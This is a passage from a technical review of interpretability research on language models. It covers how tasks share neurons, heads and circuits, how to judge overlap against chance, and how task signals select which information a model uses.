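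Other neurons seemed to have a single meaning. One in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Others fired on French text. Ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has about 524,000. The loss on other text barely changed. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they cannot prove these neurons have only one meaning, because a search could easily miss a rare second trigger.

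A neuron with one meaning may still serve several tasks. For example, a neuron that marks French could help a model to summarise, translate or continue a French text, and would then clearly have a general function. Counting the triggers of a neuron therefore does not tell us how many tasks it serves.

### Neurons in current circuits

Arora and colleagues start from tasks instead of features. In one task, subject-verb agreement, the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that choice. Leaving about 200 neurons unchanged (counting a neuron separately at each token position) and setting the rest to their averages preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating only those 200 removed almost all of it.

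Changing the activation of a single neuron can also change a model's answer. The researchers used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by values between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas" in this example.

These circuits leave out some of the most widely shared neurons. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. The datasets ranged from state capitals to addition and antonyms in several languages. The researchers reasoned that neurons that are always active provide little information about any one task. Removing them makes sense when the aim is to explain a task, but it also makes the circuits for different tasks look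 more separate than they are.

### Checking an overlap against chance

Studies of sharing often select the top neurons for each task and report how much the selections overlap. The figure means little without knowing what two random selections would give. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and we pick 400 at random for each of two tasks. On average, 160 neurons will be in both selections and 640 in at least one. There are several ways to turn this into a percentage:

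| Measure of overlap | Calculation | Result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons as a part of all those selected for either task (Jaccard overlap) | 160 / 640 | 25% |
| Shared neurons as a part of one task's selection | 160 / 400 | 40% |
| Shared neurons as a part of the whole layer | 160 / 1,000 | 16% |

In general, if each selection contains a fraction $p$ of the neurons, the Jaccard overlap to expect by chance is

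$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) developed *SelectInfer*, a method for running language models on small devices by loading only some of their neurons. For each of three tasks (question answering, summarisation and translation), they selected the 40 per cent of neurons with the largest activations in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The overlap between pairs of tasks depended on the measure used. It was 68 to 72 per cent in one comparison and 24 to 26 per cent in another, which was meant to show that each task also has its own neurons.

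They report both figures without saying which measure of overlap they used. The higher figure can't be a share of the whole layer, since no selection exceeds 40 per cent of the layer. It is well above chance whether it is a Jaccard overlap or a share of one selection, so the tasks clearly have many strongly active neurons in common.

The lower figure is much harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how overlap was measured. If it is a Jaccard overlap, 24 to 26 per cent is what random selections would give. If it is a share of the neurons selected for one task, the tasks share fewer neurons than chance predicts, and if it is a share of the whole layer, they share more. It is also unclear why the two comparisons differ so much, since Kabakibo and colleagues describe both as using the top 40 per cent of neurons for each task. The lower figure is therefore not good evidence that tasks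 have their own neurons. Claims that safety and helpfulness depend on the same neurons also need to be checked against the overlap expected by chance.

### Which tasks share neurons?

The most extensive comparison comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026). In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, they tested 46 tasks on six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". The researchers scored each neuron by

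$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt and the derivative measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activation. This estimates the result of activation patching without having to patch every neuron separately.

The top 0.1 per cent of neurons were selected for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The Jaccard overlap between these sets averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains, compared with 0.05 per cent expected by chance. In a model with 2 million neurons and 2,000 top neurons per task, two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 top neurons and two tasks in different domains about 120. Two random selections of that size would share about two.

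So the 3 per cent overlap is low compared with the overlap inside a domain, but 60 times the level expected by chance. The result also depends on how many neurons are selected. The chance level in the table comes from the formula above.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
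| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

With the top 0.1 per cent, tasks in the same domain overlap more than four times as much as tasks in different domains, but with the top 5 per cent, only 1.4 times as much. The strongest contributors are fairly specialised by domain, and the weaker ones much less so. Consistent with this, ablating the top 0.1 per cent lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in different domains.

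Part of the grouping could come from similar-looking prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for instance, use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues found that belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the effect was much smaller when they measured similarity with sentence embeddings (0.14 standard deviations) than with three simpler measures (0.38 to 0.47). In GPT-2, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, the grouping was much weaker and came mainly from the language tasks. This supports the view that the domains reflect computation as well as wording, although GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models.

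Han and colleagues found little sharing between domains, while Kabakibo and colleagues found a lot between tasks. The different scores they used probably explain much of this. A neuron that is always strongly active ranks high by activation, but if its activation is the same on both prompts of a pair, the first factor in Han and colleagues' score is zero. Their method therefore misses neurons that every task needs but that don't help distinguish one answer from another. Ranking by activation, on the other hand, can include neurons that have no effect on the answer.

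Neither method shows what the shared neurons do. If two unrelated tasks share 120 top neurons, those neurons might detect something common to both tasks, respond to unrelated triggers in the two tasks, or produce the same output for later layers to use differently.

### Mixed neurons can form separate populations

A large overlap between the neurons two tasks use does not show that the tasks share a computation, because each task may depend on a different direction in activation space. Suppose one task uses a number $a$, another uses $b$, and two neurons have activations $a + b$ and $a - b$. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But the pair of activations equals $a(1, 1) + b(1, -1)$, so removing the direction $(1, 1)$ deletes $a$ and leaves $b$ intact.

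Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) reported this kind of arrangement in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Their main test used recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating the same units at every time step. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 simple tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks that share no computational requirements. In "Anti", the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In "DM1", it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

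They trained networks with two non-linear functions, softplus and tanh. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, is never negative and comes close to zero for very negative inputs, so a unit can be almost inactive during one task. Tanh ranges from −1 to 1. Judging by how much each unit's activity varied in each task, 74 per cent of units in the softplus network specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network.

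The researchers then ablated the part assigned to each task and measured the damage with a double dissociation index:

$$\text{index} = \max(0,\; S - C)$$

Each ablation lowers accuracy on the task it targets and may also lower it on the other task. $S$ is the smaller of the two targeted drops, and $C$ is the larger of the two unintended ones. Suppose one ablation lowers Anti by 70 points and DM1 by 10, and the other lowers DM1 by 60 points and Anti by 5. The index is then $S - C = 0.60 - 0.10 = 0.50$. The index is zero if $C$ is at least as large as $S$.

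| What the researchers divided between the tasks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, no separation was visible in individual units, and searching for a better grouping raised the index only to 0.08. A rotation revealed a clear but partial separation. The rotation was trained so that each group of directions held enough information for its own task. Because this training did not directly reward leaving the other task unharmed, the ablation is a meaningful test. However, Anti and DM1 are easy to separate because they have so little in common.

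The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbours shared its grammar in one group of directions and its meaning in the other, but they did not ablate either group. Rotations again separated the two much better than individual coordinates did. But these were coordinates of a layer's overall representation (the residual stream), not MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues explain that there is no reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, so their failure to separate grammar from meaning is weak evidence about neurons.

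The principle still applies to MLP neurons, and it makes their fixed output directions less limiting. If one neuron writes along $u$ and another along $v$, activating both equally writes $u + v$, while reversing the sign of the second activation writes $u - v$. Two tasks could therefore use the same neurons in different proportions and produce results that later layers can process differently. This makes a large overlap in the neurons two tasks use weaker evidence of a shared computation than a small overlap is of separate ones.

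### Separate weights in a small transformer

Networks can also separate tasks at the level of single weights. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to perform five calculations on pairs of binary numbers: $a + b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a + b)$. A penalty on weight size encouraged the network to use as few weights as possible.

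For each calculation, the researchers estimated how much removing each weight would change the answer. They kept the weights with the largest effects, at most about a quarter of the total, and removed the rest. The reduced network could still do the chosen calculation but did worse on the others, by amounts that varied between calculations. In simpler networks without attention, they found that weights in early layers tended to serve several calculations, while those in deeper layers served fewer. They did not show this pattern for the transformer.

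The experiment's penalty and its output layout both favour separation. Without the penalty, the simpler networks showed much less separation. Each of the five calculations also has its own section of the output, so the network always produces all five answers and its last weights lead to different sections. A language model uses one vocabulary for every task, so it has no such built-in division.

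Two tasks can also use separate weights but share neurons. A neuron might contribute to both $a + b$ and $ab$ through different outgoing weights. Setting one of those weights to zero would harm only one calculation, while ablating the neuron would harm both.

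## How does the network use only the output that the task needs?

Language models seem to do much of the selection before a head produces its output. The task changes which information the head picks up, so much of what the task doesn't need never enters the output. Later layers can also respond differently to the same output in different contexts, though the measured differences are modest. Later components may also cancel unneeded results, but the evidence for this is the least direct of the three.

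### Three places to select

Suppose a prompt lists a parcel's price as 8 and its weight as 3, then asks for the price. In this invented example, an attention head at the last token copies information from the list, and the network has to answer 8.

The network could select the output it needs before the head writes anything. The question would change the residual stream at the last token, which would change the head's query, so the head would attend to the price and write only 8. To test this, a researcher could replace the query with one from a prompt with a question about the weight. The head should then write 3.

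Later layers could also do the selecting. The head writes 8 in one direction and 3 in another, whatever the question, and when the question is about price, later layers use only the price. Their parameters do not change with the question, so something else in the residual stream must turn on the components that read the price or turn off those that read the weight, as the "plus" and "minus" signals did in the invented arithmetic network. This can be tested by shifting the head's output by the same amount along the weight direction under both questions. Later components should respond strongly when the question is about weight and weakly when it is about price.

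The third possibility is that the head writes both numbers and a later component cancels the weight by writing −3 along the weight direction. Removing that component should restore the weight to the stream, and perhaps bring it into the answer.

Another way to tell these apart is to change the weight from 3 to 5 while still asking for the price, and follow the change through the network:

| Where selection happens | Does the head's output change? | What happens later? |
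|---|---|---|
| Before the head | No | Nothing changes |
| At the reading end | Yes | The change stays in the stream, but the parts that produce the answer do not respond |
| By cancellation | Yes | The change lasts until another component removes it |

### Where the task signal comes from

All three kinds of selection need a signal that identifies the task. Two 2023 papers found such signals in prompts that show a task through examples, like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →".

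Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) wanted a vector that depended on the examples but not on the query word "Corn", so they replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", and recorded the model's state at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then copied this state, the task vector, into a run that contained only "Corn →". Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without the vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

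The vector can also override the examples. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the researchers inserted the vector for picking the first, the model gave the first item in 78 per cent of cases. The paper does not explain how later layers use the vector.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced a similar signal to particular heads. Todd, Li and colleagues shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed a rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with unshuffled examples and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects and called the result a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per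 cent. Adding it in late layers worked much less well, which suggests that the vector triggers further computation rather than containing the answer.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors work mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer. In its experiments, the vectors did not work on prompts without examples in Gemma 3 models.

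Function vectors from instructions also come from a mostly different set of heads than those from examples. Yang, Li and colleagues described a signal that both kinds of prompt share in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (April 2026). They used the model's final matrix to translate each head's output into words, and found heads whose words describe the task rather than the answer. For example, one head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities" for "The capital city of Japan is" and "companies" for "The company that produces Mini E is".

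On average, 73 per cent of a task's "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and examples. The criterion for counting a head is lenient, since only one of its top ten words had to match a list of task words, in at least 10 per cent of prompts. But patching supports the claim that the two prompt styles produce a common signal. Copying the heads' average outputs from either style into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a currency, did not help in the same way. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the signal must come from other parts of the network.

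An ambiguous example in a prompt can also produce competing signals. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge" because the second pair could show either a product's maker or its country. Prompts like this weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing task.

Yang and colleagues also studied how the signal affects "retrieval heads", which write facts about a subject. For Japan, these could include "Tokyo" and "kimonos". Strengthening the lexical task heads made more retrieval heads write the correct answer, so some of the selection happens before or inside the retrieval heads, not only in the layers that read them. The evidence would be stronger if the study also showed that the retrieval heads' attention had moved.

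It is less clear which weights first produce the signal when the prompt is an instruction. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copied the trained version's weights into the base model one component at a time and checked whether the base model's state moved towards the trained model's "instruction direction". In their account, early components supply features of the instruction, middle-layer heads gather them, and later components turn the result into text. This order is partly built into the method, which treats components before a chosen layer as possible suppliers and those after it as execution.

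### Matching a query to a key

The filter heads in Llama-70B are the clearest case of selection before a component. As described earlier, copying their queries from a prompt that asks for a fruit makes the model pick the fruit from another list. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the keys by inserting the query for "fruit" and, in the same run, swapping the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78 per cent of cases. The heads therefore select an item by matching the condition in the query to the kind of item encoded in the key.

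When the question comes before the list, selection can happen even earlier, while the model is reading and marking the items. To test this, the researchers took one item's representation from a prompt whose question it answered, and the other items' representations from prompts whose questions they did not answer. They put all of these into a prompt with a different question and replaced the state at the last two tokens with the state from yet another question.

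When they made this last replacement in early or middle layers, the model picked the item with the planted mark, although that item answered neither of the other two questions. The planted mark had little effect when the question came after the list. But the two routes are not exclusive. Queries taken from prompts with the question first still worked in about 40 per cent of cases when copied into prompts with the question last. A study of only the last token could therefore miss selection that had already happened at the items.

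### Identical facts, different instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett kept a prompt's facts about three arrows (A to B, B to C and A to C) the same and varied only whether the model had to check the path through B or the direct arrow. The points have made-up names, such as Pibepaka and Kupepezi, so the model cannot use prior knowledge. If the path exists but the direct arrow doesn't, the two checks have opposite answers.

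They used two measures, influence and importance, at three heads and one later point in the residual stream. Influence is the response of a later site $j$ to a push at an earlier head $i$:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}, \qquad \delta = 2$$

Each site has a "task direction", along which its average activation differs between the two instructions. The researchers push the earlier head up or down by two standard deviations and measure the later site's position along its own task direction, which is $z_j^+$ after the upward push and $z_j^-$ after the downward one. The influence is the difference between these positions divided by 4, because the two pushes are four standard deviations apart. If the positions are 0.5 and 0.3, the influence is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. The rest of the network stays active, so the effect can reach the later site through other components.

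Importance measures the effect on the answer instead:

$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

where $m$ is the correct answer's logit minus the other answer's, and $m_i^{\text{replace}}$ is the same difference after mean ablation of site $i$. A component can keep the same importance in two tasks while its influence moves from one later component to another.

The experiment shows that influence depends on the task, but not that it changes more between tasks than importance does. In four models, the angle between the two tasks' influence profiles was larger than the angle between their importance profiles, by between 0.8 degrees (Falcon-H1-7B) and 30 degrees (Gemma-2-9B). But the point in the residual stream made up at least 97.8 per cent of the importance profile's squared length, so changes in the heads' importance could barely alter the profile's direction. With only the three heads included,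 influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

### Switching the task without changing the prompt

The next experiment used a simpler question, either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett averaged the difference between the model's states under the two questions, using prompts in which both facts were present or both absent. The two questions have the same answer in these prompts, so the difference should represent the task rather than the answer. They then added the average difference to the model's states before layer 12, at every token from the fact's number in the question to the end of the prompt.

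The edit made both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answer the other question. Each model switched its answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions required opposite answers, and stayed correct on all 512 where they required the same one. Random edits of the same size changed no answers. This result is much cleaner than that of the failed push along one "operator direction" in the small arithmetic model, but the edit is also much larger because it changes a full vector at many tokens.

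The researchers then measured what two fixed heads, H2 and H3, responded to. They changed one fact at a time, measured the mean squared change in each head's output, and calculated each fact's share of the total. Although the written question was still about Fact 1, the edit shifted most of the response from Fact 1 to Fact 2. For H2 in Gemma, Fact 1's share fell from 81.6% to 8.4%, while Fact 2's rose from 6.5% to 83.5%.

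They also restored each head's original output while leaving the edit in place, to see how much of the answer shift this would undo:

| Model and head | Rise in Fact 2's share (percentage points) | Answer shift undone by restoring the head |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 78.9 | 1.13% |
| Gemma, H3 | 97.1 | 1.61% |
| Qwen, H2 | 68.7 | 0.62% |
| Qwen, H3 | 91.8 | 1.37% |

In the first column, changing the unneeded fact hardly affects the head's output, as expected if selection happens before the head. In the same way, the parcel's weight would not affect the output of a head that attended only to the price. But the heads may not be doing the selecting themselves. They are more than halfway through their models, so earlier components may already have worked out the answer. That answer depends only on the requested fact, so any head that reads it would show the same shift.

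A measurement of all the heads fits this explanation. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch from one fact to the other, the median score in the last third of the layers after the edit was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. Late heads therefore generally make this switch, not just H2 and H3.

The restoration results also show that a head can change almost entirely in what it responds to and still contribute almost nothing to the switch by itself. In Gemma, for example, H3 changes by 97 points, but restoring it alone leaves the model answering the wrong question. Other heads may carry the same information, or the main route to the answer may bypass these two heads.

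### The same push with different effects

Mohapatra and Bassett tested for a changed effect most directly in versions of Gemma and Qwen that they had fine-tuned on graph questions. The models had to answer whether two arrows were both present. The first arrow was absent, so the correct answer was "false" whether or not the second was present. But adding the first arrow would change the answer to "true" only if the second was present.

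The experiment added the same change to H2's output whether or not the first arrow could affect the answer. This was the change that the first arrow's presence normally makes. The mean squared response in H3 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma when the arrow mattered as when it did not, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. Without the squaring, the typical response was about 18 and 24 per cent larger. This is good evidence for selection at the reading end, since the difference cannot come from what H2 writes. The selection is far from complete, because H3 still responded substantially when the arrow could not affect the answer.

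The result is less consistent than it looks from the two ratios. After the effects of scrambled pushes of the same size were subtracted, the difference was still positive for both arrows in Qwen. In Gemma, it was positive for the arrow from B to C but slightly negative for the one from A to C. The experiment also used the same instruction throughout, so it shows that another fact can change a head's effect. Only the earlier influence measurements varied the task.

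The researchers also tested whether knowing the current task helps to predict how a push will spread. For each prompt, they pushed H2 in two directions and used H3's responses to build a linear map from changes in H2 to changes in H3, once before the task edit and once after it. They then gave H2 the output it would have if one fact were different, and used the maps to predict H3's response. Using the map for the current task instead of the average of the two maps reduced the squared error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma, but by only 5.0 per cent in Qwen.

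Compared with predicting no response, the task-specific map removed about 82 per cent of the error in Gemma but only 19 per cent in Qwen. A linear map built from two pushes described Qwen's heads poorly, so choosing the right map could not improve the prediction much. Influence may therefore depend on the task as much in Qwen as in Gemma, despite Qwen's small improvement, but the result gives little support to task-dependent influence in Qwen.

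Later MLPs may be responsible for some of these differences. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied a prompt that asked Qwen3-4B to pick a number from 1 to 30. The model chose 17, but briefly raising one neuron's activation before the answer changed its choice to 15. Both numbers start with the token "1", so the researchers could follow the edit's effect on the second digit.

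At that step, the researchers replaced the output of one head in layer 33 and, separately, the outputs of the other 31 heads. The two replacements were almost equal in size, and each directly raised the log-odds of 7 over 5 by about 0.02, but the final effect was 0.153 for the single head and 0.034 for the others. When they held the outputs of the last two MLPs fixed, this gap shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025. These MLPs must therefore respond to something in the heads' outputs that the outputs' direct effect on the answer does not show.

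This comparison involves two outputs in one prompt rather than one output in two tasks, so it identifies a possible mechanism for selecting outputs where they are read but doesn't show that a task controls the selection. The prompt was also unusual because 17 and 15 were nearly tied. Only one of 12 new wordings met the conditions for repeating the test, and with that wording the gap fell from 0.147 to 0.010.

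### Narrow channels between heads

A later component can ignore most of what a head writes simply because of its weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied this in GPT-2 Small, where inhibition heads make a mover head avoid the repeated name. They measured how strongly one weight matrix writes into the directions that another reads:

$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

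The bars with the subscript $F$ denote the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If everything $W_1$ writes is at right angles to everything $W_2$ reads, the score is zero.

The scores for whole heads were too noisy to show which pairs interact, so the researchers split each head's OV matrix into 64 pieces, each of which writes along a single direction. Only one or two pieces of each inhibition head scored highly with the mover head. One piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. Deleting the top piece from one head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 per cent, though deleting head 7.3's top piece made little difference.

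The researchers next replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one such direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first name or the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a position rather than a name, which would make it useful in any task that requires avoiding an earlier item.

The researchers tested this with lists of objects in which all but one object was mentioned again, and the model had to name the one left out. A single direction could point the mover head to at most two objects, but three directions together could handle more. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different objects, though the regions began to break up when the list reached about nine or ten objects. Setting the channel to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on lists of three objects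 from 64 to 86 per cent. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the region, so this shows that the mover head can be controlled, but not how the model could find the answer itself.

These channels explain how a head could write several results without each one disturbing every later component. But the weights are the same in every task, so switching between tasks requires a task signal that changes what enters the channel or what the component reading from it does next. The researchers also looked for a narrow channel into the keys of an induction head and did not find one, so not all heads pass information this way.

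### Removing what the task does not need

A model could also start with information for many tasks and remove most of it. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model might answer "President" when the user wants "Male". Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that examples in the prompt help by removing such alternatives from the model's state at the last token.

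They first trained a filter that replaces the state $h$ with

$$h\, W_{\text{enc}} W_{\text{dec}}$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ reduces the state to a few numbers and $W_{\text{dec}}$ expands it again. In Llama 3.2-1B, whose stream has 2,048 dimensions, a filter that let through at most two greatly improved accuracy on judging film reviews without examples. The original accuracy was near zero.

Besides removing information, the filter rewrites what remains into the form the output needs. Retraining only $W_{\text{dec}}$, the half of the filter that does this rewriting, changed the model's labels from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B", with 84 per cent accuracy. The rewriting could account for much of the improvement.

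The researchers then looked for the same process in the unmodified model. As they added examples, a growing share of the variation in the model's state lay in the directions that the filter preserved. They called a head a "denoising head" if ablating it reduced this share, and then ablated these heads together. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six classification datasets with eight examples. In the "label missing" rows, the correct label does not appear in any of the examples, so a head that copies labels cannot supply it.

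| Model and examples | All heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, ordinary | 71.0 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, label missing | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, ordinary | 74.0 | 68.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, label missing | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |

The denoising heads clearly matter, especially when the label is missing, but the measure used to find them cannot show whether they remove irrelevant variation or add variation relevant to the task. Suppose the relevant variation is 2 and the rest is 8, so the relevant share is 20 per cent. Removing 6 from the rest raises the share to 2 / 4, or 50 per cent, and adding 6 to the relevant part raises it to 8 / 16, also 50 per cent. The researchers closely examined one denoising head and found that it attended almost entirely to the text in question. That is at least as consistent with adding relevant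 information as with cancelling the rest. A more direct test would be to ablate the heads and check whether answers to other tasks, such as "President", come back.

Removal also can't be the only way a model selects a task. Instructions raised accuracy but barely changed Cho and colleagues' measures of removal. Filters helped with naming a person's profession, but no filter helped with naming a country's capital. The researchers' explanation is that many people share a profession, so the model can discard what distinguishes them, while each country has its own capital, so the model must keep what distinguishes one country from another.

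The copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small is a better example of cancellation because researchers know what it suppresses and how. However, it suppresses predictions that would repeat an earlier word, not the results of an unwanted task.

### Which kind of selection does each result support?

Where selection happens depends on which component one wants to explain, so the table names the component in each case. When an inhibition head changes the mover head's query, selection happens before the mover head, but for the inhibition head it happens afterwards, when the mover head reads its output. The four-head repair of the colour task used the same kind of link.

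| Result | Kind of selection | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped queries and keys (Sen Sharma and colleagues) | Before the filter heads' output, through attention | Strong for selecting items by meaning |
| Stronger lexical task heads (Yang and colleagues) | Before or inside the retrieval heads | Moderate; the effect varies widely between tasks |
| Edited task, same prompt (Mohapatra and Bassett) | Before H2 and H3 | Strong that selection has happened by then, weak on which component does it |
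| Identical push to H2 (Mohapatra and Bassett) | At the reading end of H2 | Moderate; small effects in fine-tuned models |
| Fixed late MLPs (Huang and Liu) | At the reading end of layer 33's heads | Weak; very few prompts and no change of task |
| Narrow channels (Merullo and colleagues) | At the reading end of the inhibition heads | Strong for the channel, but it does not choose the task |
| Ablated denoising heads (Cho and colleagues) | Possibly cancellation | Weak; adding relevant information would look the same |

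## Can a circuit found for one task be said to belong to that task?

A circuit found for one task often belongs to that task only in part. In language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, removing the heads and MLP blocks found for one task harms that task little more than removing those found for another. Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific to their task, but they change a lot from one example to the next. Much of this difference in specificity comes from the whole MLP blocks. Searches limited to attention heads give an intermediate result, with a core set of heads that many tasks rely on and other heads that matter mainly for one task.

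### Four tests of a circuit

A circuit is necessary if removing it harms the task, and sufficient if it can do the task with the rest of the network ablated. It is consistent if mostly the same parts matter across examples of the task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

A circuit can pass tests of necessity, sufficiency and consistency but still fail a test of specificity. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit for addition and another for naming capital cities, then measures a model's accuracy (%). The figures are invented.

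| Change to the model | Addition | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 90 |
| Remove the addition circuit | 10 | 8 |
| Remove the capitals circuit | 12 | 6 |
| Remove random parts of the same number and kind | 80 | 78 |
| Keep only the addition circuit | 91 | 84 |

Suppose also that the addition circuit contains 90 per cent of the parts that matter in a typical addition problem, so it is consistent. It is necessary, because accuracy on addition falls to 10 per cent when it is removed but only to 80 per cent when random parts are removed. It is close to sufficient, since it scores 91 per cent alone. But accuracy on addition falls by 85 points without the addition circuit and by 83 points without the capitals circuit, so the same parts do addition and name capitals about equally well.

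Even the older tests are hard for many published circuits to pass. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict standards. The circuit had to match the full model's performance, the rest of the network could hold no information about that performance, and the circuit could contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits built into a model by hand met all three. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, the induction circuit met two standards and a circuit for completing code documentation met one. The circuits for the name task and for comparing years met none, although all four did better than random parts of the network.

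### Six tasks in five models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured the necessity, consistency and specificity of circuits for six tasks in five models. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, easy science questions and hard science questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

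For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers paired the prompt with a similar one that had a different answer. They then used two methods to estimate how much each part of the model contributed to the difference. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) multiplies the change in a part's activation by the average gradient of the answer's log-probability along a path between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) replaces that gradient with one from a modified backward pass.

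Li and Subramani defined an example's circuit as the top 10 per cent of parts, and a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model). Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

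They then set each task's circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. Necessity is the damage beyond that of a random control, as a fraction of normal accuracy, which would be (80 − 10) / 95 = 0.74 in the invented table. For specificity they used the gap

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. Comparing different circuits on the same task matters because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others.

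| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but not very consistent. The neurons' consistency is still well above chance. If 10 per cent of the neurons were picked at random for each example, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. There are also exceptions to the averages. For example, removing the neuron circuit for the name task did not change accuracy on that task.

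Consistency can be high even when the model can't do the task. Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. The same heads and MLP blocks recurred most reliably within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to guessing on addition and the multiple-choice questions.

Circuits differed more between methods of finding them than between tasks. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Anyone who refers to "the addition circuit" should therefore say which method found it.

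### The part played by whole MLP blocks

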